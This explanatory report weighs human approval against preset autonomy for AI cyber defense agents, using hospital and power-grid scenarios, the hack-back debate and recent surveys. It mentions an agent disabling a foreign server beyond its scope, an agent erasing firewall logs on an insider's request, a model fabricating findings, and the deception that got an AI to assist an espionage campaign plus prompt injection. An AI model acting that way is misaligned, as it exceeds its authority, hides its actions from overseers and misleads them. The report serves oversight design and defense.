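# What objectives and limits autonomous cyber defense agents should be given

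## What these agents do and why the hack-back debate bears on them

An autonomous cyber defense agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out responses to attacks on a computer network without a person approving each one. Software has long helped detect intrusions, but people have mostly decided how to respond. The argument for automating the response too is speed. On the eve of Russia's ground invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, attackers released HermeticWiper, a program that deletes the software a computer needs to start. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had analyzed it within hours, yet it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later.

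Whoever deploys such an agent has to give it an objective and some limits. The objective is what people train or instruct the agent to achieve, expressed as a reward, an instruction or a ranking of priorities. A limit is a rule the agent may not break, even when breaking it would serve the objective. Many limits concern scope, the set of systems the agent has authority to act on. People disagree about how tight the limits should be. Some want a human to approve every consequential action. Others favor preset autonomy, which lets the agent act without approval inside boundaries that people fixed in advance. Still others would let agents act against attackers' own systems. Much of this disagreement repeats an older one about hacking back, which means entering, disrupting or damaging a system outside one's own network in response to an attack.

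### From signal to response

The agent repeatedly reads data, judges what is happening, picks an action and carries it out. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a NATO research workshop, lists the data an agent could use: network traffic, event logs (records of logins, file access and the like), hardware readings such as processor load, and monitoring inside the operating system. It also lists information about the mission the network serves as an input. Without mission information, an agent has little basis for distinguishing a server that a hospital ward depends on from a spare laptop.

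Attacks are hard to recognize because attackers hide their activity. An infected machine is often controlled by a server elsewhere, and Kott and colleagues note that the traffic between them can look nearly identical to ordinary background traffic. Software that looks for known attack patterns misses new attacks, while software that looks for anything unusual catches some of them but also raises many false alarms.

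The workshop report proposes that the agent choose an action by trying several methods in order, moving to the next only when it has found nothing acceptable. It begins with patterns learned before deployment, which settle the unambiguous cases, and then applies machine learning to the current situation and the results of past actions. If that fails, it asks a human operator if one is reachable and there is time. Otherwise it works out a short tree of possible moves and their consequences and looks for a tolerable one. The last resort is a fail-safe that people loaded beforehand. Kott and colleagues leave open what the fail-safe should be (doing nothing, shutting down, acting on weaker evidence than usual), because no single answer suits every mission. A separate review step must accept any proposed action before the agent carries it out.

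Microsoft's Defender, a commercial system, runs a narrower version of the loop. It combines signals from devices, accounts and email into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and cuts them off. Microsoft reports a confidence level of 99% or higher for these actions, based on production data, and lets a customer's staff undo all of them. At 99%, roughly one detection in a hundred would still be wrong, and the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses. In an older ransomware case that Microsoft described, the software cut off a hijacked account about half an hour into the attack, when the intruders tried to use it to encrypt machines remotely. The intruders tried again later that day with other hijacked accounts.

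### Scripts, trained policies and language models

The simplest defensive agents follow a script, which security teams call a playbook. For example, when a certain alert fires, the agent blocks the address that caused it. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) describes these agents as running fixed sequences of actions without reasoning. Their behavior is easy to predict, but they cannot respond to attacks that the playbook doesn't cover.

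Reinforcement learning replaces the script with trial and error. The agent tries actions in a simulated network, one program scores the results with a number called the reward, and another adjusts the agent so that it tends to get higher rewards. Many repetitions produce a policy, a rule that links what the agent observes to what it does. The agent's objective is therefore a formula, and whether any formula can capture what defenders want is a separate question. Lohn and colleagues describe the "gyms" where researchers train these agents, including CybORG, an openly available simulator from Australia's defense research organization. The gyms they examined covered only a small fraction of the actions open to a real defender. Frydman and colleagues add that the resulting policies are opaque and hard to transfer between environments.

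An agent can also be built around a large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in which the model repeatedly plans, acts and reflects, with a memory and tools for tasks such as searching logs or running code. The agent's objective can be a paragraph of plain English. The tools matter when setting limits, because an agent that can run arbitrary commands can attempt far more than its owner intended.

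COHORT gives some idea of how well this works. One language-model agent proposes a defense, another turns it into commands for real firewalls, switches and routers, and a third criticizes the result. The researchers then replay the same attack on an emulated company network and check that legitimate connections still function. Across 1,782 attempts against four attacks, including ransomware, 46.7% of the defenses both hindered the attacker and kept the network connected. A single agent with the same model and tools succeeded 10.7% of the time. The model was small (GPT-5.4 mini), and stronger models may do better. The attackers followed a fixed script and did not adapt.

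Other designs make the agent look ahead before it acts. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) uses a planning procedure from reinforcement learning to counter the language model's tendency to invent facts and lose track of context. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) adds a digital twin, a working copy of the network. On a test network of 33 components, its small, locally run models had recovery rates 18 to 31 percentage points higher than those of leading language models without the framework.

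Most of this remains in the laboratory. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defense system in operational use, though they were considering agents with a wide choice of actions. In 2026, according to Frydman and colleagues, defensive agents still mostly run in simulators or execute playbooks. This is especially true of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Security teams use language models daily to sort alerts and investigate incidents, but a person usually makes the decision. Products that act on their own have a narrow range of tasks. Microsoft's combines several kinds of machine learning, including small language models, with a short list of containment actions. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports the general release of an agent that contains account hijackings when its confidence is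 high.

Surveys also show that unsupervised AI response is a minority practice. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 79% of respondents in security operations used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 39% used AI for automated incident response, but only 7% of those with AI deployments called them fully autonomous. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that 14% of security professionals let AI take remedial action with no human involved. Darktrace, a security company, reports from the same survey that 70% let AI act with human approval and 13% let it only recommend. The 7% and 14% figures come from different questions, so they are not estimates of the same quantity.

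### The range of responses and where hacking back begins

Defenders have many options between watching an attack and striking back at its source. The table orders the main ones by how far they reach.

| Response | What the agent does | Where the effect falls | Hacking back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Records activity and alerts staff | Own network | No |
| Containment | Isolates a machine, blocks traffic or revokes a password | Own network, legitimate users included | No |
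| Decoys | Offers fake machines or files, to delay intruders and study them | Own network | No |
| Alarm beacon | Hides code in a file that raises an alarm if someone removes the file | Own network | No |
| Tracking beacon | Hides code in a file that reports on the computers a stolen copy passes through | Outside systems | Disputed |
| Takeover | Enters the attacker's server and seizes control of it | Outside systems | Yes |
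| Destruction | Deletes data on that server or disables it | Outside systems | Yes |

Active defense is the usual name for measures between passive protection, such as a firewall, and hacking back. Some security specialists use the term to mean traps inside one's own network, as the Carnegie Endowment (2018) observed, and others consider it a euphemism for retaliation. *Into the Gray Zone*, a 2016 report from George Washington University, tried to settle the meaning by ranking techniques by risk, with decoys at the low end and beacons in the middle. Near the top it put dismantling botnets (networks of infected computers under an attacker's control) and "rescue missions" into an adversary's network to recover stolen data, both to be done only in close cooperation with government. The report is not entirely consistent, since it elsewhere classes breaking in to retrieve or delete stolen data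 as offensive.

Tracking beacons are hard to classify. The thief carries the code out with the stolen files, so the defender never breaks in, but the code then runs on a computer whose owner never agreed to it. The Heritage Foundation's *Next Steps for U.S. Cybersecurity in the Trump Administration* puts techniques for identifying the attacker in a category of their own, attribution, between annoyance and attack. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* defines a hack back broadly enough to include a counterattack that only collects evidence. A rule against entering, disrupting or damaging outside systems would narrowly permit most beacons. Such a rule is also practical for machines, because an owner can list its own systems far more easily than it can specify a defensive intention. However, companies now keep so much data on other firms' servers that it isn't always clear what belongs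 on the list.

### The debate over hacking back

"Active defense" began as a military term. In the 1970s, US Army general William DePuy used it for a mobile land defense in which counterattacks stayed within the contested area. Companies later took up the idea without that restriction. In 1999 Conxion, a firm that hosted the World Trade Organization's servers, was flooded with junk traffic and sent it back, swamping the server it came from. *Into the Gray Zone* recounts that in 2004 the company Symbiot began selling a platform with graduated countermeasures, from decoys and quarantine up to sending an attack back to its source. Automation has therefore been part of this debate for more than twenty years.

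The best-known advocate of letting victims hack back is Stewart Baker, former top lawyer at the US National Security Agency. He told Congress in 2013 that defense alone would never solve the problem and that victims should be able to pursue thieves under government oversight. In *Ethics of Hacking Back*, Lin (2016) found most expert opinion against him and cited two surveys in which fewer than a fifth of respondents supported the practice. Opponents raise four objections, each of which applies differently when the responder is a machine.

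Attribution means establishing which machine, person, group or state is behind an attack. Attackers work through other people's computers, so a victim who strikes back at the visible source may hit the wrong party. A human analyst with doubts can wait or call someone, but an agent needs a rule, so somebody must decide in advance what it has to be sure of and how sure it has to be. Microsoft's 99% figure is about whether activity inside a customer's systems is malicious, which is much easier to establish than who sent the intruder.

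The next worry is collateral damage, which is harm that a response does to the defender's own legitimate users or to bystander systems (those that belong to neither side but that the attacker uses or the response affects). CircleID (2017) warned that hacking back easily hurts innocent parties and that an attacker could trick a defender into striking a third party. This trick is more attractive against software, because anyone who learns which signals trigger a program can trigger it at will. The agent's sensors are also in its own network, so unless its designers specifically account for damage elsewhere, that damage never appears in the agent's data and its objective doesn't penalize it.

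Escalation is a rise in the intensity or extent of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. Lin's list of the chief fears about hacking back includes the risk that a strike on foreign networks could start a cyberwar between states. Machines leave people less time to call a halt, so designers have to decide when an agent must stop and wait. They also have to account for misaligned behavior, which is conduct that departs from what the people responsible for the agent intended, even if it satisfies the objective as written. For example, an agent instructed to stop an attack might disable a foreign server because that would stop the attack. The foreign government could easily think someone had ordered the agent to do this.

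The final issue is legal authority. Laws against unauthorized access, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States, presumably forbid counterattacks too, although Lin pointed out in 2016 that no test case had settled the matter. These laws rest on the principle that the use of force belongs to the state. Defenders of hacking back answer that a state that cannot protect people online has weakened its claim to that monopoly. An employee can consult a lawyer before acting, but an agent has whatever permissions someone configured, so authority becomes a matter of who sets the agent's scope and what records it keeps. Lohn and colleagues list logs of each decision and its rationale among the requirements for a trustworthy system, partly so that reviewers can check that the actions were lawful and proportionate.

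### A hospital under attack

Suppose a hospital runs an agent of this kind, built on a language model and able to execute commands. Ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that its operators can demand payment, starts spreading from a few office computers through a hijacked staff account. The infected machines are exchanging traffic with a controlling server abroad. That server runs on a small clinic's computer, which the attackers took over weeks earlier and the clinic still uses for its patients. The hospital's agent can see the foreign address and the traffic, but not the clinic's patients or who the attackers are.

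The agent could do any of the following, alone or in combination:

- keep recording, and alert the hospital's staff;
- suspend the hijacked account, isolate the infected computers and block traffic to the foreign address;
- disconnect a medication-records server that the ransomware has not yet reached but that the wards are using;
- put decoy patient files in the intruders' way, with or without a tracking beacon inside;
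- send the address to the police, to the clinic's internet provider or to the clinic itself;
- break into the clinic's computer to look for decryption keys and for traces of the attackers;
- take over the controlling server and order the ransomware to stop;
- delete the hospital's stolen records from the clinic's computer, or disable the machine altogether.

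## The case for human approval of every consequential action

Under the most cautious view, an agent may watch, analyze and recommend on its own, but a person must approve any action that could do serious harm if it were a mistake. The hospital's agent could record the suspicious traffic and alert staff without asking. It would need permission to disconnect the medication-records server, and perhaps to suspend the hijacked account, whose real owner might be the surgeon on call.

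People often know things that the agent doesn't. A night-shift administrator may remember that a contractor started work last week and that the odd traffic is his, or she can phone a hospital ward to ask what would happen if the server went down. Much of this information is never logged. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) note in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a research agenda from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, that agents trained by reinforcement learning choose containment steps quickly but struggle with contextual reasoning. Language models reason better about context, but they still can't take into account information they haven't been given.

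Human approval also makes a person answerable for the decision. She knows that managers can question her about it afterward, which gives her a reason to look carefully, though who bears legal responsibility is a separate matter. The law of armed conflict depends on human judgment too, since someone has to weigh military necessity against harm to civilians. However, Dotterrer and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can sometimes act in the spirit of that law without a person in the loop, and they think agents may avoid some of the errors that people make under stress.

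Finally, a person can refuse an action even when attackers have manipulated the agent that proposes it. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so an attacker may be able to redirect it by planting a sentence in a file, which is called prompt injection. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which researchers bypassed 12 recently published defenses against such attacks, with success rates above 90%. A reviewer has a good chance of noticing the manipulation if they check the proposal against other evidence, but not if they read only the agent's summary.

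### Who works this way

US Army Cyber Command is the most prominent example. In August 2026 its head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, told a conference that people were still responsible for all risk and that no agent had yet been free "to assume risk on their own behalf" (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*). The command already had 17 groups of agents searching the Defense Department's network every day, and its leaders met daily to discuss which risks a human should answer for and which an agent could. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that two months later all the work still had a human in the loop, and a governance board was deciding which tasks agents might do unsupervised.

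US Cyber Command, the joint command that the Army's unit serves, takes a similar position. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in April that the command was testing different levels of human oversight but had ruled out full autonomy. Its chief AI officer, Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, said it would never release a tool with no human in the loop. Human approval is also usual outside the military, if the 70% of security professionals in Darktrace's survey are typical.

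The Army clearly rejects unsupervised work by agents for now, but its public statements leave open whether a person approves every consequential action. "In the loop" usually means that the agent cannot proceed without a person, while "on the loop" means that a person watches and can step in. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Eubank used both phrases in August and described agents working "with a human watching". Ceder writes that the agent teams check in with the human team daily, but a daily check-in does not amount to approving each action when the software can act within seconds.

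The Army does not treat the arrangement as permanent either. In DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), Eubank said that so far none of his agents had strayed and that the command planned to reduce its guardrails gradually. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) cites documents showing that the military is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries. That effort fits poorly with a lasting rule of human approval, at least for offense.

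### What approval requires

Approval adds safety only if the reviewer can catch a bad proposal, which requires time to review it and information that doesn't come solely from the agent. In a 2025 espionage campaign (described below), the attackers' AI model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including passwords that didn't work. A defensive agent could make the same kind of mistake, so an administrator who reads "account confirmed as hijacked" should be able to open the login records behind that claim.

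Much of the research on this problem concerns explanation. It is hard to tell from the neural network of an agent trained by reinforcement learning why the agent acted. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that operators must understand this before they can judge whether to intervene, since a wrong defensive action may disrupt friendly systems or open a gap for the attacker. They cite a review of human-AI teams which found that features of the interaction, especially explainability, had the greatest effect on whether people came to trust the AI and kept trusting it. They also cite research which found that a decision people saw as unethical badly damaged their trust in both the agent and the organization using it.

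To support this view, an explanation should help operators reject more of the bad proposals without also rejecting more of the good ones. That would be a better test than operators' trust, because a fluent explanation could make them more comfortable and lead them to approve more mistakes.

Reviewers must also be competent in the work they review. Army Cyber Command assigns each agent the same work role as a human and trains it to the same standard, which at least means someone on staff knows what good work in that role looks like. The command also planned training in what AI can and cannot do. Keeping reviewers competent may get harder over time, because analysts learn on the routine cases that agents take over first.

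The person asked to approve an action must also have a real option to refuse it. If the agent goes ahead when nobody answers within a minute, the person has a veto, which is weaker than approval. The NATO workshop's design would not satisfy this view, because the agent consults an operator only if one is reachable and there is time. Incentives matter too, because an analyst whose manager blames her for breaches but never for outages will soon approve everything.

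### Automation bias and overload

Even a competent reviewer with time to spare may accept a machine's proposal without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable and some without. The people without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments. Security teams work in a different setting and may be more suspicious by profession, but they face much the same temptation.

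Better agents make the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because errors become rare. Suppose an agent's proposals are right 99% of the time and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones. In 200 reviews she will, on average, see two bad proposals and stop one, and the other 199 reviews will only delay the response.

The number of proposals is a further problem. At five minutes per review, one analyst working an eight-hour shift without a break gets through 96. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, so a few agents could quickly fill the analyst's queue. Attackers could also fill it. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that offensive agents could pursue thousands of targets at once and further strain defenders who already suffer from fatigue. They recommend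 using AI to filter and rank the alerts. This would shorten the queue, but the reviewer would then depend on one AI system to choose which of another's decisions she sees.

### How fast attacks move

The main objection to approval is that the attack continues while the agent waits. Most published timings come from security companies, which study their own customers' incidents and have a commercial interest in making attacks seem urgent. According to ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* (2026), attackers in 2025 took an average of 34 minutes to spread within a network after first gaining access. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026), using the same data, reported that this was 29% faster than the year before and that the fastest case took four minutes. A staffed team that got its alert promptly could approve a containment step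 within 34 minutes, but could not count on doing so within four.

In ransomware attacks, one criminal group often breaks in and then hands access to another group, which carries out the attack. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. A minor-looking alert may therefore already involve a serious attacker by the time anyone reads it, although the 22-second figure doesn't measure how quickly attackers spread through a network.

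Other intruders move slowly. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that the median time attackers spent inside a network before anyone noticed them rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers. After two weeks of undetected access, another ten minutes for a person to review the response makes little difference. Approval adds delay only after the alert, so slow detection can waste far more time than slow approval.

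A 2025 espionage campaign shows how much of an attack can run without people. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. The operators persuaded the model that it was doing defensive testing for legitimate security firms. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests per second.

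Human operators made the campaign's biggest decisions. They approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Operators also had to check the model's claims, and Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by a company that tests AI models for security risks, concluded that this checking slowed the campaign.

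The attackers themselves used human approval at a few critical points, which added minutes to operations that lasted hours. Defenders can take some encouragement from this, but the comparison is not quite fair to them because only attackers can pause an attack whenever they like.

Since then the method has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen. In one intrusion, the attackers went from a stolen developer token (a credential that lets software log in) to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they couldn't. A defender who approves every new blocking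 rule by hand would struggle to keep up.

Government tests suggest that attackers may soon need even less human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack on it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved attack in 3 of 10. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by August 2026 four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step attack, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model developed for open release, completed it in 1 of 10 attempts.

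These networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models started with access to them. AISI also limited the attempts by the amount of text processed, not by time, so the results show that an attack can run without people but not how many minutes a defender would have. Results against real software are mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model succeeded in 59% of attempts at multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Dotterrer and colleagues had reported a score of zero on the same benchmark for the older GPT-5.2 Codex. Yet GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor at evading detection (52% compared with 51%) and never succeeded against fully hardened targets.

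### Which actions can wait

Supporters of approval can accept most of this evidence and still argue that a few kinds of action account for most of the damage a defensive agent could do, and that those actions can wait for a person's approval. If the hospital's agent wrongly suspends an account, someone loses ten minutes while the help desk restores it. If it wrongly disconnects the medication-records server, wipes a machine or acts on the clinic's computer abroad, the harm may be serious and hard to undo. On the earlier assumptions, it takes 200 reviews to prevent one mistake, which is too much work for account suspensions but may be well worth it for the server.

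Requiring approval is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm the attack does while the agent waits. The expected harm prevented is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer notices, times the damage the action would do. Automation bias makes reviewers less likely to notice errors, and faster attacks do more harm during the wait, so both weaken the case for approval. Neither matters much when the action could be disastrous and the attack is slow.

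The reply is plausible, but it rests more on examples like these than on measurements of damage. It also depends on urgent actions and dangerous ones being mostly different, and sometimes they are the same. If the ransomware is two minutes away from the medication-records server, disconnecting the server may be the only way to save it, and waiting for approval is then a consequential choice too. Small actions can also add up. An agent that suspends 400 accounts one at a time has shut down the hospital, even though no single suspension looked important. A cap on suspensions per hour would catch this, but only if someone thought to set one beforehand.

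The reply also concedes part of the argument, because once the agent may suspend accounts without asking, supporters of approval and supporters of preset autonomy disagree mainly about which actions need approval. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reported that the Army is already planning to let administrators adjust that boundary according to risk, in a program called Project Griffin. For actions that still need approval, qualified staff must always be available. A hospital that wants a person to decide about the medication-records server needs someone awake at three in the morning who understands both the network and the wards.

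## The case for preset autonomy inside the defended network

Supporters of preset autonomy want people to make the hard decisions before an attack starts. At a hospital, for example, managers, doctors and security staff would agree on rules for what the agent may do, write them down and test them. The agent would then act within those rules without asking anyone, and only on the hospital's own network. It could cut off an infected office computer, but it could never touch a computer at a clinic abroad.

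Besides speed, supporters expect better decisions from rules set in advance. The people who write the rules have time to ask hospital wards how long they can manage without a server, which an administrator called at three in the morning is less able to do.

Agents should be restricted to the defended network because the network's owner can authorize changes to its own machines, knows roughly what they are for, and can usually repair a mistake. The owner generally can't do any of this for a stranger's computer.

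### The governance latency gap

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, develop this view for critical infrastructure, mainly power grids. Their central idea is the "governance latency gap", which arises when a system can stay safe only by acting faster than human judgment, authorization and accountability procedures allow. For example, a grid operator may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. More staff would not close this gap. Yazdinejad et al. conclude that people should exercise their authority when they design the system, since they can't do so when it acts.

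Their concern is with systems that choose. A playbook carries out a decision that a person has already made, whereas an agent weighs the context and picks one of several permitted responses. Yazdinejad and colleagues consider fully agentic defense largely conceptual or at an early stage, but they argue that the adaptive tools now entering use already raise the same problems. In their account, machine-speed defense breaks four assumptions behind current rules:

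- Someone identifiable makes each decision. After an incident, a regulator may ask who isolated part of the network and learn that nobody did so at the time. Designers, vendors, operators and owners all share the responsibility.
- People notify others before taking a drastic step. An agent may block another company's traffic before anyone has warned that company.
- Observers can follow a decision as it happens. At machine speed, investigators have to reconstruct it afterward from logs and other records.
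- The effects stay in one jurisdiction. Containment in one country may disrupt systems in another, and international norms presume that a human intended the action.

Lazer and colleagues similarly argue that most existing controls assume an AI system is short-lived, has a narrow task or has a human in the loop.

The gap is widest in the grid example. Defenders usually have minutes to respond to ransomware in a hospital, so human approval remains possible for some actions. Grid engineers have long dealt with a version of this problem. Protection relays, which cut power when they sense a fault, act in a fraction of a second without approval, and the engineers who choose the settings are accountable for them. This precedent supports the case for preset autonomy. However, a relay measures something physical and follows a fixed rule, while a defensive agent has to judge whether activity is hostile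 when an opponent is trying to mislead it.

### A power grid under attack

To test current rules, Yazdinejad and colleagues imagine an agent that watches a substation's control network. It detects what look like malicious commands to the protection relays and classifies them as a high-confidence threat. Within milliseconds it isolates the affected parts of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside sources and sets up decoys. It may not alter the relays' safety logic or operate physical switches without human authorization.

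Each action makes sense to an engineer, but no operator approved any of them, and the effects might reach a neighboring grid before anyone there knows the cause. The scenario, which the paper describes as stylized, identifies questions that regulators would face but gives no evidence about how often such an agent would be right.

They propose four principles in response. An agent should act only within an "autonomy envelope", a documented set of permitted actions, forbidden targets, time limits and safe fallback states. It should hand control to a person when it crosses an "escalation threshold" (escalation here means passing a decision upward, not intensifying a conflict). Outside parties should be able to audit its decisions. Operators should coordinate across borders by notifying any neighbors an action may affect, sharing standards and agreeing on communication channels in advance.

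The paper suggests ways to evaluate these systems, such as counting how often one summons people unnecessarily and how often it fails to summon them when it should. It leaves the thresholds to operators and regulators. It also leaves unclear how an agent should handle deception, which it lists both among the responses the agent may use automatically and among the actions for which it should summon a person.

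### Designing the bounds

People first list every action the agent could take, then sort the actions by reach (whom and what they affect), reversibility, and how much harm an error would do. For example, staff can unblock an address in seconds, but they can't restore a file after its only copy is deleted. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends classifying actions in a similar way, by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies insist that designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision itself could escape a limit by misjudging the risk.

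Next, people decide how confident the agent must be before it acts alone. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *C* the harm the action does if it is a mistake, and *L* the harm a real attack does while the agent waits for a person. If that person would always judge correctly, waiting has an expected cost of *pL* and acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The agent should therefore act alone when

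*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If wrongly suspending an account is as harmful as leaving a real hijacker alone for ten minutes, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly disconnecting a server is nine times as harmful as waiting, the threshold is 90%. That threshold drops to 50% when ransomware gets so close that waiting would do as much harm as a mistaken disconnection. A fixed threshold for each action is therefore too crude, and the rules need to specify which circumstances change the threshold.

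The calculation also depends on the agent's estimate of *p*. About nine in ten of the cases it rates at 90% should be real attacks. The hospital has to check this on its own network, where unusual but innocent behavior may differ from what the vendor tested. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises buyers to run such tests before production use and to include noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity.

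Each action also gets an expiry time. Yazdinejad and colleagues would let an autonomous action continue past its limit only if a person renews it. Without an expiry time, a mistaken block on a supplier could last until the supplier complained. An intruder who knows when a block ends can wait until then, but the hospital could reduce this risk by restoring a suspended account only after its owner has changed the password. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* also calls for expiry timers when one agent delegates authority to another, so that temporary permissions don't become permanent.

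The rules must then specify when the agent has to involve a person. Yazdinejad and colleagues combine four tests: time, confidence, risk and effects on outsiders. If any of these crosses its threshold, the agent must ask for authorization or switch to a mode with less authority. Their examples include an action that affects another organization, a block that keeps widening and a system that nears its safety margin. Attackers could exploit the confidence test by confusing the agent until it switches to the reduced mode, so that mode should still allow some basic containment.

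A stop mechanism lets people halt the agent without its cooperation. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice that organizations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the NCSC also urged tight access controls and sandboxing, which means running an agent in an enclosed environment.

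A defensive agent's stop mechanism creates an extra problem because attackers would want to trigger it. The mechanism needs strong protection, and simpler defenses must take over when the agent is stopped. People should also decide in advance whether the agent's existing blocks stay in place after it stops.

The last component is a log that the agent can't rewrite. Yazdinejad and colleagues want it to link each event to the data the agent received, its assessment and its action, and to record which versions of the model and the rules were in force. Cryptography can make tampering visible. For instance, each entry can include a code computed from the previous entry, which will no longer match if that entry is changed. The Australian agency and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs, so a separate system must do the recording. In their example, a malicious insider asks an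 agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it to.

### The hospital's settings

The table shows an illustrative set of bounds for the hospital. A real hospital would have to work out its own numbers.

| Action | Confidence needed to act alone | Time limit | What summons a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the hijacked account | 50% | 30 minutes | More than 10 suspensions in an hour |
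| Isolate an infected office computer | 70% | 4 hours | More than 20 computers isolated at once |
| Block traffic to the foreign address | 50% | 24 hours | Signs that staff use the address for their work |
| Disconnect the medication-records server | 90%, or 50% if ransomware has reached a machine connected to it | 15 minutes | Every use, as the agent acts |
| Wipe a computer | Never alone | None | Every proposal, before the agent acts |
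| Enter or disrupt the clinic's computer | Forbidden | None | Any attempt |

If ransomware threatens the server, the agent may disconnect it and call the duty manager at the same time. The server reconnects after fifteen minutes unless she extends the disconnection, so someone must always be available to answer the call.

The wards must also have a recent copy of the medication records that they can open without the server. If nobody has saved one recently, the rule is unsafe no matter how well the agent follows it. Preset autonomy therefore creates routine work for the staff, and the hospital has to keep checking that they do it.

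### More autonomy in wartime

The bounds on an agent's autonomy can change from day to day. On April 27, 2026, the US Army invited 14 senior technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. The US Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike among the companies. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent group, helped design and moderate the exercise. In the scenario, a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyberwar, and an adversary's AI adapts its attacks on Army networks faster than human defenders can respond.

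According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, each executive suggested ways to handle the crisis, then took questions from officers and officials. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reported that participants also discussed how to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents and which processes the Army could eventually automate fully.

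The main idea from the day was a "risk continuum". Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked whether the level of human involvement should depend on the situation, since the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. Lt. Gen. Eubank of Army Cyber Command said his biggest lesson was that the Army had to decide how much risk to accept from agents, and he told his team to work out what the continuum should look like. Lohn and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in 2023 and asked whether some actions should always require a human.

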